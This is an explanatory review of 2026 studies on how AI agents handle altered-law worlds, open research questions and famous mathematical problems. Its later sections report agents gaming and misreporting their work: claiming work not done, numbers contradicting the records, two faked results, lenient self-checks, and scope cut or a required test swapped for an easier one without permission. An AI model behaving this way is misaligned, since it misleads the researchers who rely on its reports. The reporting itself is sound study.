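Agents can learn a great deal in a world that contradicts their training. *ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an invented programming language, AlienCode, and an invented system of formal logic, AlienLogic. Each comes with a manual that describes the ordinary rules, many of which are false there. In AlienCode, the interpreter changes every whole number by an undocumented bitwise operation with 27, so a program that should print 100 prints 127. A command for picking an item from a list counts from one, not from zero as described in the manual.

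Ten AI systems received the manual and some worked examples, then had four rounds to run programs or submit proofs and read the results. After each round, they tried to solve 70 new tasks without tools, and a program checked every answer. Each system made three separate attempts at each world.

Before the systems explored, none of their attempts at AlienCode scored above 15.7 per cent. After four rounds, Claude Opus 5 reached 89.0 per cent in its best attempt and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 88.1. Seven of the ten systems passed 60 per cent. Extra time to think did not produce this gain, since systems given the same number of turns but no results scored between 0.5 and 11.0 per cent. The invented logic is closer to ordinary logic than AlienCode is to its ordinary counterpart, so scores on it started higher, at 34 to 52 per cent, and the best attempts rose to between 59.5 and 81.0.

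In the first round of one attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol ran a short program that picked several items from a list and cut out a slice. Every result differed from the value expected from the manual, and together the results revealed two shifted counting rules that affect 51 of the 70 tasks. By the end of the round, the system could state 28 of the 31 hidden rules, up from 8, and its score had risen from 11.0 to 81.9 per cent.

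The results were much less reliable than the best scores suggest. Kimi K3's three attempts at AlienCode scored between 5.7 and 79.0 per cent, although it used nearly all its permitted tool calls each time. When a system answered the same questions again without exploring further, its score typically changed by less than five points. Even when a system had correctly stated every rule a task required, it still failed the task about a quarter of the time.

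Some of this difficulty comes from applying strange rules, even when the systems know them. Systems that received the complete AlienCode rules and did not explore scored between 28.6 and 85.2 per cent. In AlienLogic, every system scored at least 95 per cent under the same conditions, so the hard part there was finding the rules. Zhang and colleagues had no version of either world with ordinary rules, so they could not directly measure any drop in scores from familiar to altered rules.

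### Evidence that the agent never gathers

When two explanations fit everything an agent has seen, the agent can test them with an experiment for which they predict different results. In one simulated room, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, and changed back at the next collision. They might have been swapping colours, or each ball might have been flipping between red and blue regardless of the other's colour. GPT-6 Astra collided two red balls, and both stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

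In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), twelve models explored 15 rooms, 14 of which had one altered physical law. The prompt gave no research task and did not hint that anything was unusual. A discovery counted only if the report stated the law correctly and the recorded experiments supported it. GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7 per cent of runs in the altered rooms, and the other eleven models made none.

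In another room, an unseen force pushed a red ball north, and pushing or throwing any movable object suspended that force for ten units of time. While holding the blue ball, GPT-6 Astra noticed the red one start to move. It postponed its planned collision test, measured the delay and found the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar movement but carried on with its plan, so it never ran the experiments that could have explained the movement.

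These scores are low partly because nobody had asked the agents to look for new laws. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to find a law, warned it that the physics might be altered and gave it a clue about the room, its rate rose, but only to 28.6 per cent. Raising the limit from 100 to 500 turns did not help, because the agent stopped after about 40 turns either way.

The ability to choose experiments varies a lot between models. In SciGame's altered versions of recent relations, GPT-6 Astra was accurate in 41.7 per cent of runs with four preset experiments and 98.6 per cent when it chose its own, though it usually ran many more. GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy fell from 30.6 to 5.6 per cent when it chose its own. With only eight experiments, Astra also did worse when it chose them itself, and was accurate in 30.6 per cent of runs compared with 65.3 per cent with preset ones.

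Choosing an experiment may also help an agent understand the result. Zhang and colleagues gave each system the experiments from its own best AlienCode attempt and had it replay them without choosing any. The median score was 41.2 per cent, compared with 67.4 per cent for the original attempts. A fixed set of experiments that did not depend on the system gave 5.7 per cent. The comparison between replays and original attempts is uncertain because it sets one replay against the best of three attempts, and three replays by one system scored 47.1, 10.0 and 46.7 per cent. In AlienLogic, replaying the experiments worked as well as choosing them.

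### A familiar law that survives the evidence

An agent may also keep a familiar law after collecting evidence against it. In one of Chauhan's altered worlds, drag, the resistance that slows a moving object, is proportional to speed to the power 1.6. The familiar law makes it proportional to speed. In one run, the agent found a best exponent of about 1.54 but reported linear drag because that law was simpler.

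The reported law even passed the prediction test. Its error was 0.02 on later data and 0.08 on a new starting condition, and anything up to 0.10 counted as a pass. All five runs with altered drag passed this test, but only one found the right law. Drag brings objects to rest, so different drag laws can soon give similar motion. The gravity runs showed the reverse pattern. In four of five, the agent found an exponent near 2.3, but only one of the five predicted the later orbit accurately enough to pass. Chauhan suggests that small errors in the coefficients may have built up over many orbits.

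To tell whether an agent is clinging to a law or just can't think of a better one, Zhao and colleagues gave it both. In this version of SciGame, the agent receives the formula

G(x; s) = (1 − s) × g(x) + s × g′(x)

where g is the original law, g′ is the altered one, and s is secretly either 0 or 1. The agent only has to work out which. GPT-6 Astra was accurate in every altered classic world, and with the newer relations a single experiment was usually enough. GPT-5.6 Luna was accurate in 88.3 per cent of the original classic worlds but only 31.7 per cent of the altered ones, even though the correct formula was on the page. For the strongest model, then, a stubborn prior doesn't seem to be the main problem. For a weaker one it might be, although mistakes in using the altered formula could also contribute.

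Older models also often disregarded evidence in ordinary science. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks such as identifying the substances in a solution or planning how to make a molecule. The researchers labelled the steps in a sample of the records, 619 of them according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* In 68 per cent of these records, the agent ignored evidence it had gathered. In 71 per cent it never updated a belief, and only 26 per cent included a belief revised because a test had refuted it. One of the researchers, N. M. Anoop Krishnan, told Science News that even with clear contrary evidence the AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan".

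These figures are weaker evidence about unfamiliar problems than they first appear. The agents ignored evidence more often in routine workflows (82 per cent), where ignoring a result may do no harm, than in tasks that required them to test hypotheses (60 per cent). Ríos-García and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and used one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to label the steps. However, they found that the choice of harness explained little of the variation in success, which suggests that better prompting alone would not fix the problem.

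An agent that gives up a false theory still has to find the correct one. In *ULTRADISCOVERY*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) taught agents a false theory at the start of the experiment, so the agents' belief in it did not depend on pre-training. The theory was that every visible object is a separate individual that works at its own rate. In fact, several objects could be parts of one hidden individual, which worked through each of them in turn. Every so often most of the world stalled, and the agents had to explain why.

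When the agents had to find a replacement theory themselves, they rejected the false theory in their notes in 46.1 per cent of runs on average. None of the eleven models in the main comparison proposed the hidden individuals. When the evidence was scattered around the world, agents given a description of how the hidden law works made 14.8 interventions per run, up from 5.0 without it, but made only about one more of the 18 possible findings. Two stronger systems, running in their developers' own harnesses, made about twice as many findings as the eleven models did in the same worlds, but neither proposed the hidden individuals unaided.

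### Enough data and the wrong equations

An agent may fail because it lacks data or because it lacks ideas. In *UNSATZ*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) designed an experiment to separate the two causes. The agent is placed in invented worlds without an ansatz, a trial form of a theory. One task describes two populations in a small ecosystem, but the agent isn't told that each feeds on a hidden resource that the other uses up.

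The agent has a limited budget for experiments. It can start a population at a chosen size, disturb it, hold it fixed or run the system for longer. It writes a set of equations, and software estimates the coefficients. The final equations must then predict the results of hidden tests, which involve conditions outside the usual range, new interventions and much longer runs. In most worlds, the threshold for success is an average error below a tenth of the system's natural variation, even on the hardest group of tests.

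The two strongest agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, solved 48 and 38 of the 80 worlds, while seven other models solved between 17 and 24 each. On the 64 worlds without built-in randomness, GPT-6 Astra solved 39, and nine classical and neural methods combined solved 14. Those methods could not choose their own experiments, but they received up to three datasets for each world, including the one GPT-6 Astra had collected. They did much worse than GPT-6 Astra on the 48 worlds with systems that change over time, solving 4 while it solved 30. On the 16 static and causal worlds, they solved 10 and GPT-6 Astra solved 9.

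The nine agents failed in 490 runs altogether. For each of these, Ji and colleagues fitted the true equations, with the coefficients left unknown, to the data the agent had bought. In 268 runs, or 55 per cent, the fitted equations passed the hidden tests. In another 180, they passed only if the fitting began from the true coefficients, so the data contained enough information but the right values were hard to find. The data were inadequate in the other 42 runs.

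The team also swapped equations and data between agents, using worlds that GPT-6 Astra had solved. GPT-6 Astra's equations passed in 193 of 210 cases when fitted to a failing agent's data. The failing agents' equations passed in 11 of 197 cases when fitted to GPT-6 Astra's data, so better data would rarely have made the wrong equations pass.

This is strong evidence that the agents lacked the right equations, but it doesn't show that their experiments were good enough. Data that can determine the coefficients of the true equations may not be enough to rule out false equations, which an agent must also do if it doesn't already know the true ones.

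One of DeepSeek v4.1 Flash's attempts at an ecosystem shows the difference. Its first equations fitted the data fairly well, and a revision cut the error on those data by 76 per cent. On the hidden tests, however, the revision raised the error from 0.29 to 126. At the lowest feeding rate, the new equation for the growth of the second population, b, was:

db/dt = −0.427b + 0.441b²

The population shrinks below b ≈ 0.97 and grows without limit above it. The agent's experiments at that feeding rate never went above this threshold, so its data didn't expose the error. A single experiment starting from a larger population might have revealed it.

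Other failures came from equations that had the right parts in the wrong relationship. In a network of twelve connected elements, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek both identified all 16 connections. GPT-6 Astra's equations had the influence of one element on another level off as the gap between them grew, and its error was 0.094. DeepSeek made every influence proportional to the gap, and its error was 0.97. Most runs still failed when the team gave four agents measurements of every hidden quantity. Their successes in 18 worlds rose from 8 to 17 out of 72 runs.

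An agent may also produce a good formula and then submit a worse one. Huang and colleagues checked the formulas that models tried while working on fixed sets of real data. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4-mini's best attempt scored 0.14 higher than its final answer on average. The gap was 0.03 to 0.04 for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. The models evaluate their formulas mainly by how well they fit the data they already have, but a formula can fit well and still be scientifically wrong. In one nuclear-physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula included a resonance (a sharp peak in the response) that does not exist.

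Such errors are hard to detect from the agent's written explanation. In SciGame's altered versions of recent relations, GPT-5.6 Terra's explanations scored 0.815 out of 1 when it chose its own experiments, but its formulas scored 0.060 for prediction and only 1.4 per cent were exact. The judge, another language model, knew the true law and gave credit for describing the effects of the inputs correctly and for staying within the evidence, so an agent could score well by cautiously describing the direction of an effect even when its equation's predictions were useless.

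### Stronger models and more realistic worlds

Stronger models lose less when the laws change, but progress is uneven. In Huang and colleagues' simulators, GPT-6 scored 14.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 at recovering the structure of the hidden law. On real data, its gains of about one point in fit and in scientific validity were too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.1 in the same simulators, below the older GPT-5.5's 58.3. A model's rank in AlienCode also poorly predicted its rank in AlienLogic. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, tied for third in one and came last in the other.

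Measurements in SciGame and ExplorationBench contain no noise, so one clear contradiction is enough to refute a law. In a real laboratory, the same reading might come from a dirty sample or a faulty instrument, and an experienced researcher would be right to suspect those first. Ignoring a contradiction is therefore hard to justify in these invented worlds, but an agent that succeeds in them may still struggle with noisy real data.

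Two of the experiments include noise. Ji and colleagues add random errors to each measurement. Huang and colleagues copy the scatter found in the real data for each problem, but reduce it where it would hide the law. They aim for the hidden law to account for at least 90 per cent of the variation, which is cleaner than the data in many fields. Their tests on real data also contain the best evidence that models can improve on published work. For the 46 problems whose published formulas no model could recall, GPT-6 found a formula that fit better than the published one 59 per cent of the time, though a better fit does not establish that the formula describes the real mechanism.

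In an altered world the familiar law always fails, so an agent could raise its score by distrusting everything it had learned. That policy would work badly in real research, where established laws usually hold and most surprising readings are mistakes. Yang and colleagues tested for this distrust by including a room with ordinary physics. They rejected 36.1 per cent of the reports on it, because the agents claimed altered laws that didn't exist or gave unsupported explanations of normal behaviour. DeepSeek Flash, for instance, noticed that a ball travelled further on a grey tile and concluded that the tile had less friction, but the tile was decorative and the ball had already been moving before each push.

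## What agents do with research questions nobody has answered

When researchers build an invented world, they know its hidden law and can mark an agent's answer right or wrong, but they can't do this for an open research question. Instead, they follow the agent's work from the choice of an idea to the finished paper and look for points where the agent replaced the task with a more familiar or easier one.

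### Choosing an idea

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, studied the first step. They grouped papers into 155 research areas, such as pancreatic cancer treatment and offshore wind power, across 12 fields. In each run, an agent received five related papers from one area and had to propose a research question and a method. Five agent designs and five language models produced 219,655 usable ideas. Four of the designs could also search for other papers available at the time. Every prompt included a request for novelty, which in the Agent Laboratory design was for ideas "unlike anything seen before".

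To measure how widely the ideas spread, Tang and Yang used an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two vectors u and v is:

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The breadth of a set of ideas is the average distance between all pairs in the set. AI ideas from the same area had an average breadth of 0.554, which is 7.5 per cent below the 0.599 for an equal number of human papers. Ideas from different models were on average 0.570 apart, so mixing models didn't close the gap.

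The ideas also stayed close to the papers the agents had read. Tang and Yang measured the distance from each idea to the average vector of its five starting papers. This distance averaged 0.322 for AI ideas and 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five. Only 10.5 per cent of the AI ideas had a research question that was absent from the starting papers, but 90.4 per cent had a new method.

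Some of the gap in distance comes from how the comparison was set up. An agent read all five papers and had to build on them, but a human paper counted even if it cited only one of them in passing. The human papers also came from many authors with different training and equipment. Four of the five models were small, with 8 to 35 billion weights, though the larger GPT-5.4 did no better on breadth (0.518, compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers). Mathematics was the only field where AI ideas were not more concentrated than human ones.

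How far an agent's ideas moved from its starting papers depended heavily on the agent's design. A model that answered a prompt with no search stayed closest, at a distance of 0.265. Agent Laboratory reached 0.382, near the human figure, but its ideas had the lowest breadth of the five designs, meaning they were the most similar to one another.

An idea close to existing work can be good, and most human research is incremental. Tang and Yang estimated the value of the ideas from the citations of the most similar human papers, and AI ideas generally scored lower. But when they tested this method on human papers, its estimates correlated at only 0.155 with the papers' actual citation scores. The study is therefore only weak evidence that the agents' ideas are poor, though it is good evidence that agents search a narrow area.

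### Building the experiment

An agent can propose an unusual idea and then write code that doesn't implement it. Trehan and Chopra saw this repeatedly in their four attempts, three of which failed. Their system used Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose ideas, plan experiments and evaluate results, and Claude Code to program, run the experiments and write the paper. They started from more than 135 published papers and chose four ideas after asking the source papers' authors for advice.

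Claude Code often relied on what it had learned in training instead of following its instructions. When told to search for the latest version of a software library for the card game Hanabi, it skipped the search and installed a version it already knew. When loading a dataset of harmful requests, it assumed the columns had their usual names. It also kept using an outdated command for a cloud computing service, even though the project's files contained the current documentation. After an error, it often blamed the library and went back to the old version. The agent that measured an unusual drag exponent but reported the textbook law also favored prior knowledge, though it disregarded a measurement rather than a written instruction.

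Agents also replaced difficult designs with simpler ones. One attempt was meant to combine two published methods, a learned simulation of an environment with random events and a search through possible sequences of actions. The two parts had to be trained together, which was slow, and the run hit the time limits of its tools after 1 per cent of the planned steps. Claude Code treated the slowness as a fault and rewrote the program around a standard actor-critic method, in which one network picks actions and another estimates how good they are. The new program was more efficient but could no longer be used to test the combination of the two methods.

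In another attempt, a mistake in reproducing the baseline, an existing system, led to one simplification after another. Trehan and Chopra also describe a case in which the AI went on to test a hypothesis even though its baseline performed 95 per cent below the established results, so beating that baseline would have meant nothing.

The fourth idea was to detect jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) by measuring how much the model's answers vary in meaning. The method worked badly, and the paper explained why. Agents4Science 2025, a venue that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the paper along with 47 of the other 253 valid submissions. The human reviewer and two of the three AI reviewers rated it a borderline accept. The third AI reviewer gave it a strong accept and found no significant weaknesses.

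This success needed more human help than the label "autonomous" suggests. Some of the experimental output was degenerate, which went unnoticed until a person stepped in, and the researchers worked with Claude Code on two rounds of edits, one to tone down exaggerated claims. Peer review is also too inconsistent for one acceptance to prove much. The failures are just as hard to generalise from. Trehan and Chopra tried only four ideas, used models from 2025, and noted problems as they came up instead of counting them. Short time limits on the tools caused some of the drift, which a better harness might have prevented.

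### Judging and revising

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave their agents much more time and money. In their method, shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the question.

The team ran two such evaluations, with papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and can be controlled. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source harness called OpenClaw. It had six days, $3,000 of model credit, additional credit for specialised processors, and full web access.

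An author from the personas paper gave the agent's work 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, and an author from the tabular paper gave it 1. Both scores mean rejection. The reviewers complained of badly chosen data, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and dense writing, but the literature reviews and engineering impressed them. The agents had rented processors, repaired crashes and run hundreds of experiments, with human help on only a few matters such as a harness bug. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ones.

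The agents' research went wrong after those hypotheses failed. Kirgis and colleagues describe five failure modes: the agents misjudged what makes research publishable, responded to problems without creativity, did not abandon dead ends, managed time and money badly, and drifted from their instructions.

The tabular agent shows how the first three combine. It tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, using small or artificial tests that could easily have missed a real effect. It had about 110 hours left before the original deadline, but instead of changing direction again, it wrote a paper arguing that no signal inside the model could do the job. Six failed attempts are weak evidence for that claim, and Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this step "a huge leap".

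The agents could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, such as the use of hand-picked examples. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, whereas an experienced researcher might have redesigned the study after repeated rejections.

Both agents also finished with more than half their model credit unspent. The personas agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring several methods, but it settled on one after five hours. The agents followed their initial instructions less closely as the work went on. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them at the conference, and one agent never used the paid review it had been told to get.

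Some of these failures are more closely related to unfamiliarity than others. An agent could forget a page limit in any long project, even a routine one. Rejecting a new approach too early has more to do with unfamiliarity, because on a familiar problem the agent could recall which approach usually works and how large a test that approach needs.

The team repeated the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, to check whether the model or the harness had caused the earlier problems. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. It found a dataset with a real shift, an improvement on the artificial ones. But its experiments were again too small, and it made no original contribution.

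Two questions are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the problem. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 restarts in the tabular run and five in the personas run, and the agent lost some of its context each time. The task also required a paper, so an agent with no positive result had little choice but to write up a negative one. None of this explains why the agents stopped exploring so early when they had the time and money to continue.

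Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their results in the final papers. Subordinate agents invented or misreported a result in five cases, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check such work, caught each one. A larger study published in October 2026 found far more problems of this kind.

### Fifteen follow-up papers

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers. The scientists proposed 15 research directions in quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry, materials science and related fields. As far as they knew, nobody had published any of them. About half were exploratory. One was to find where a theory of interacting laser beams in a plasma stops making correct predictions. There was no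 single score to improve, and the agent had to decide which experiment would answer the question.

Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, a detailed description of the task, and suitable computers. It had no time limit and could use the internet. If it stopped, the system restarted it up to five times so that it could review and continue its work. A paper then had to meet three conditions:

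- **Integrity:** the paper gives an honest account of the work. Its numbers must come from the recorded results, for example, and its stated method must match the code.
- **Completeness:** the submission contains all the required parts, such as training logs and a plan written before the experiments.
- **Sufficiency:** the research reaches the standard that the scientist set in advance.

An AI agent drafted the detailed criteria behind these conditions, and the scientists reviewed and edited them. The agents could read all the requirements before they started. GPT-6 Astra graded each paper four times, and a criterion counted as met if the model judged it met at least three times.

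Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met all three conditions. Of these papers, 114 failed the integrity check, only one was complete, and none reached the scientist's standard. The table compares the agents. Its last two columns give the average share of criteria met, and the direction-specific criteria cover both completeness and sufficiency.

| Agent | Papers passing integrity, of 15 | Integrity criteria met | Direction-specific criteria met |
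|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% | 44% |

The most common integrity failure was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which affected 90 papers. In 85 papers, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. The agent faked results outright in only two papers, where it typed them into the code and presented them as computed.

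On the scientific side, 120 papers broke requirements about method or procedure, 104 had inadequate analysis or explanations, and 83 missed targets the scientist had set. Several directions allowed negative findings, so a poor result was not always a failure. More often, the agents fell short because they did not carry out the study the scientist had described.

### How incomplete work passed the agents' own checks

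Lee and colleagues also studied how the agents worked. They randomly sampled 64 run records from an earlier set of 105 papers, not from the full 135. The sample includes runs from all nine agents except GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. An AI agent searched the records for three types of behaviour chosen in advance, and three of the researchers then checked every label.

In 58 of the 64 runs, the agent was too lenient in checking its own work. In 34, it noticed it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall instead of fixing it. In 21, it reduced the scope of the study without permission. The six runs without lenient checking were all by GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the only one of the seven agents to pass the integrity check on any paper.

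One run by Claude Fable 5 shows how an agent can check its work and still miss a large gap. The agent planned to test four families of kernels, a type of mathematical function, at two settings, 6 and 7, but its launch program included those families only at setting 7. It later wrote a second program to confirm that every experiment had finished. This program took its list of experiments from the launcher, so it could not detect the four that the launcher had left out, and it reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete. The agent continued to trust this result in later reviews.

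Kimi K3 also made a comparison easier, though less obviously. Its task was to extend a quantum model of plasma waves and test it against an independent equation from plasma physics. A disturbance grew in the quantum model, but nothing grew in the first classical reference the agent tried. After many attempts, the agent replaced the required plasma equation with the classical limit of its own quantum model. Agreement with that reference could show that the two calculations were consistent, but not that the model described a plasma. The agent disclosed some of the difficulty, and Lee and colleagues did not conclude that it had meant to deceive.

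GLM-5.3 scaled down an image-processing project that called for 64 filters after estimating that the full set of runs would take 30 hours. It used 16 filters with fewer and smaller images, then counted the experiment as passed. There was no deadline, and the agent had not tried the full-sized version and found it impossible.

The best agents also stopped before reaching their goals. GPT-5.6 Sol was developing a new way to describe the surroundings of an atom in a metal. Its method beat the existing one in one test, but it did worse when both used all the data and on all three additional metals. The agent made substantial attempts to improve the method and acknowledged that it had missed its targets. It then wrote the paper and checked that the experimental records were complete, which doesn't show whether the method is any good.

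### Whether unfamiliarity caused the failures

These four studies show that agents often fail at open research, but they don't show that unfamiliarity is the cause, because none of them had the same agents carry out a familiar project of similar length for comparison. Many of the recorded failures could easily happen on familiar work too. For example, an agent might report 400 rounds of training when the logs show 320, whether or not the research question is new.

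Lee and colleagues deliberately included eight source papers from 2024 or earlier and seven from 2026, which might have offered a partial test. They do not report pass rates separately for the two groups, but their labels for the 64 audited runs allow a rough comparison.

| Behaviour | Older source papers (33 runs) | 2026 source papers (31 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient checking | 29 | 29 |
| Shortfall recognised but not fixed | 15 | 19 |
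| Reduced scope | 10 | 11 |

All three behaviours were slightly more common with the newer papers. This is very weak evidence for an effect of unfamiliarity, because the differences are small and the two groups contain different mixtures of agents. The age of the source paper is also a poor measure of unfamiliarity, since every follow-up direction was new, even those based on older papers, and the agents always had access to the original paper.

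Lee and colleagues also did not ask human teams to do the same 15 projects under the same criteria. Human researchers make mistakes in their records too, and many would probably fail a check that required every planned file and number to be in order. The lack of a human baseline matters most for completeness, because 128 of the 135 papers had inadequate files or records.

Strict grading makes the results look worse. A paper failed the integrity check if it missed any of its roughly 18 criteria. If an agent meets each criterion independently with probability p, it meets all 18 with probability p¹⁸, which is about 70 per cent when p is 0.98, 15 per cent when p is 0.90 and almost zero when p is 0.65. These figures are not far from the actual results, so the contrast between 11 honest papers and none exaggerates the difference in how carefully the agents worked.

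Lee and colleagues also tried a more lenient standard that required a paper to meet only 90 per cent of the criteria for a condition. Under it, 13 of GPT-6 Astra's papers passed the integrity check, as did nine each from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. None of the other six agents' papers passed. Only 12 of the 135 papers came within this margin of the scientists' standard. The strictness of the original standard therefore explains much of the failure among the best agents, but little among the others.

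The results also depend on the judge. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and criteria. It passed 12 of them on integrity, while the original judge had passed six. The team also traced a sample of reported numbers by hand. They estimated that about four in five of the numbers without proper support were real results from the agent's files, attached to the wrong experiment, measurement or run. Papers that failed the integrity check had therefore usually given a careless or misleading account of real work rather than invented data.

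Human review also supports the finding that the papers fell short scientifically. Researchers who wrote the original papers read follow-ups by three of the agents without knowing which agent had written which. The automated judge agreed with all 41 of their judgments about whether a paper had achieved its goal. This agreement is weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy if nearly all those judgments were negative, because a judge that failed every paper would also have agreed with nearly all of them.

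Task length is harder to rule out as an explanation. Agents that ran for longer wrote worse papers, but mainly because the slowest agents were also among the weakest. The median running time was 19.5 hours for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.3 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Lee and colleagues therefore compared papers by the same agent using Somers' D, which is roughly the share of pairs in which the longer run scored higher minus the share in which it scored lower. The result was −0.02 for integrity and −0.06 for the direction-specific criteria, both too close to zero to count as an effect. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also found no effect of running time on integrity after accounting for the agent and the task.

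That is good evidence that length alone doesn't make a run's records messy. It is weaker evidence about the effect of task length, because the agents decided when to stop. A project that would take a human team months may require more sustained work than any of the nine agents can manage, which may be why the runs were short. The loss of instructions that Kirgis and colleagues observed over several days fits this explanation.

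Weak harnesses probably caused some of the failures, but they don't account for the differences between models. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra used the same harness in *Into the Unknown*, and the number of honest papers rose from six with Sol to 11 with Astra. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also used the same harness as each other, and the proportion of integrity criteria met rose from 60 per cent with Opus 5 to 90 per cent with Opus 5.5. Kirgis and colleagues got much the same failures from two harnesses, although they changed the model at the same time. They had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their first harness after some trial runs, with little success.

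A better harness could still fix particular problems. It could list the required experiments directly from the task description and compare that list with the files, which would have revealed the four runs missing from Claude Fable 5's study. This check needs no scientific judgement, but it would not have helped GPT-5.6 Sol improve its description of atoms or helped the tabular agent choose a seventh approach.

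The open-endedness of the tasks may matter as much as their unfamiliarity. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a similar agent had built and released a phone app without help, and that agents have become much better at reproducing published research. Those tasks can be checked by whether the app runs or the numbers match. In the follow-up projects and the shadow evaluations, the agent had to decide for itself whether a result was convincing and when to start again. These tasks were both new and hard to check, so the experiments don't show which hurt the agent's research more.

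## How exact checking lets AI solve famous open problems

An unsolved problem in mathematics is new to everyone, but a computer can check a proposed proof step by step. AI solved several of the most famous unsolved problems in 2026. These results are the strongest evidence that models can succeed even when the answer is missing from their training data.

### What AI proved in 2026

In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a smooth flow can break down. The proof shows that it can, because a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time while its total energy stays finite. The flow in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium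 Prize Problem* (2026) is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it shrinks.

About 10,000 agents running an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours. OpenAI's staff asked some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. They also set easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (a fluid's internal friction). Nearly 100 agents solved that problem in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents over from the other prize problems, gave them the Euler solution, and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

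In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a central question in the theory of quantum computing. The conjecture is about polynomials that take bits as inputs and have values between 0 and 1. A bit's influence measures how much the polynomial's value changes when that bit flips. The conjecture says that if a polynomial of degree d varies by more than a negligible amount, at least one bit's influence is above a minimum that depends on d but not on the number of bits. PSI's proof gives a minimum of roughly 1/d⁶.

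Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains how the conjecture relates to quantum computing. If a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, its chance of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, work out the polynomial that remains, and repeat until the polynomial barely varies, which gives the likely answer. A quantum computer therefore can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) credits an in-house research system running a non-public Anthropic model. Aaronson does not know how much the system, as opposed to the model, contributed.

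The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. This limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had asked an unreleased version of its model Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof found with Claude. Alpöge started the search in a simpler setting, then steered it towards another where two ideas might be combined. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Claude made a key suggestion near the end.

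Two more results followed within days. Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the famous P ≠ NP problem. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes it as a statement about the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. The circuits of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. OpenAI also proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so the best possible methods multiply two n × n tables in roughly n^2.25 steps.

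### Many attempts and one exact check

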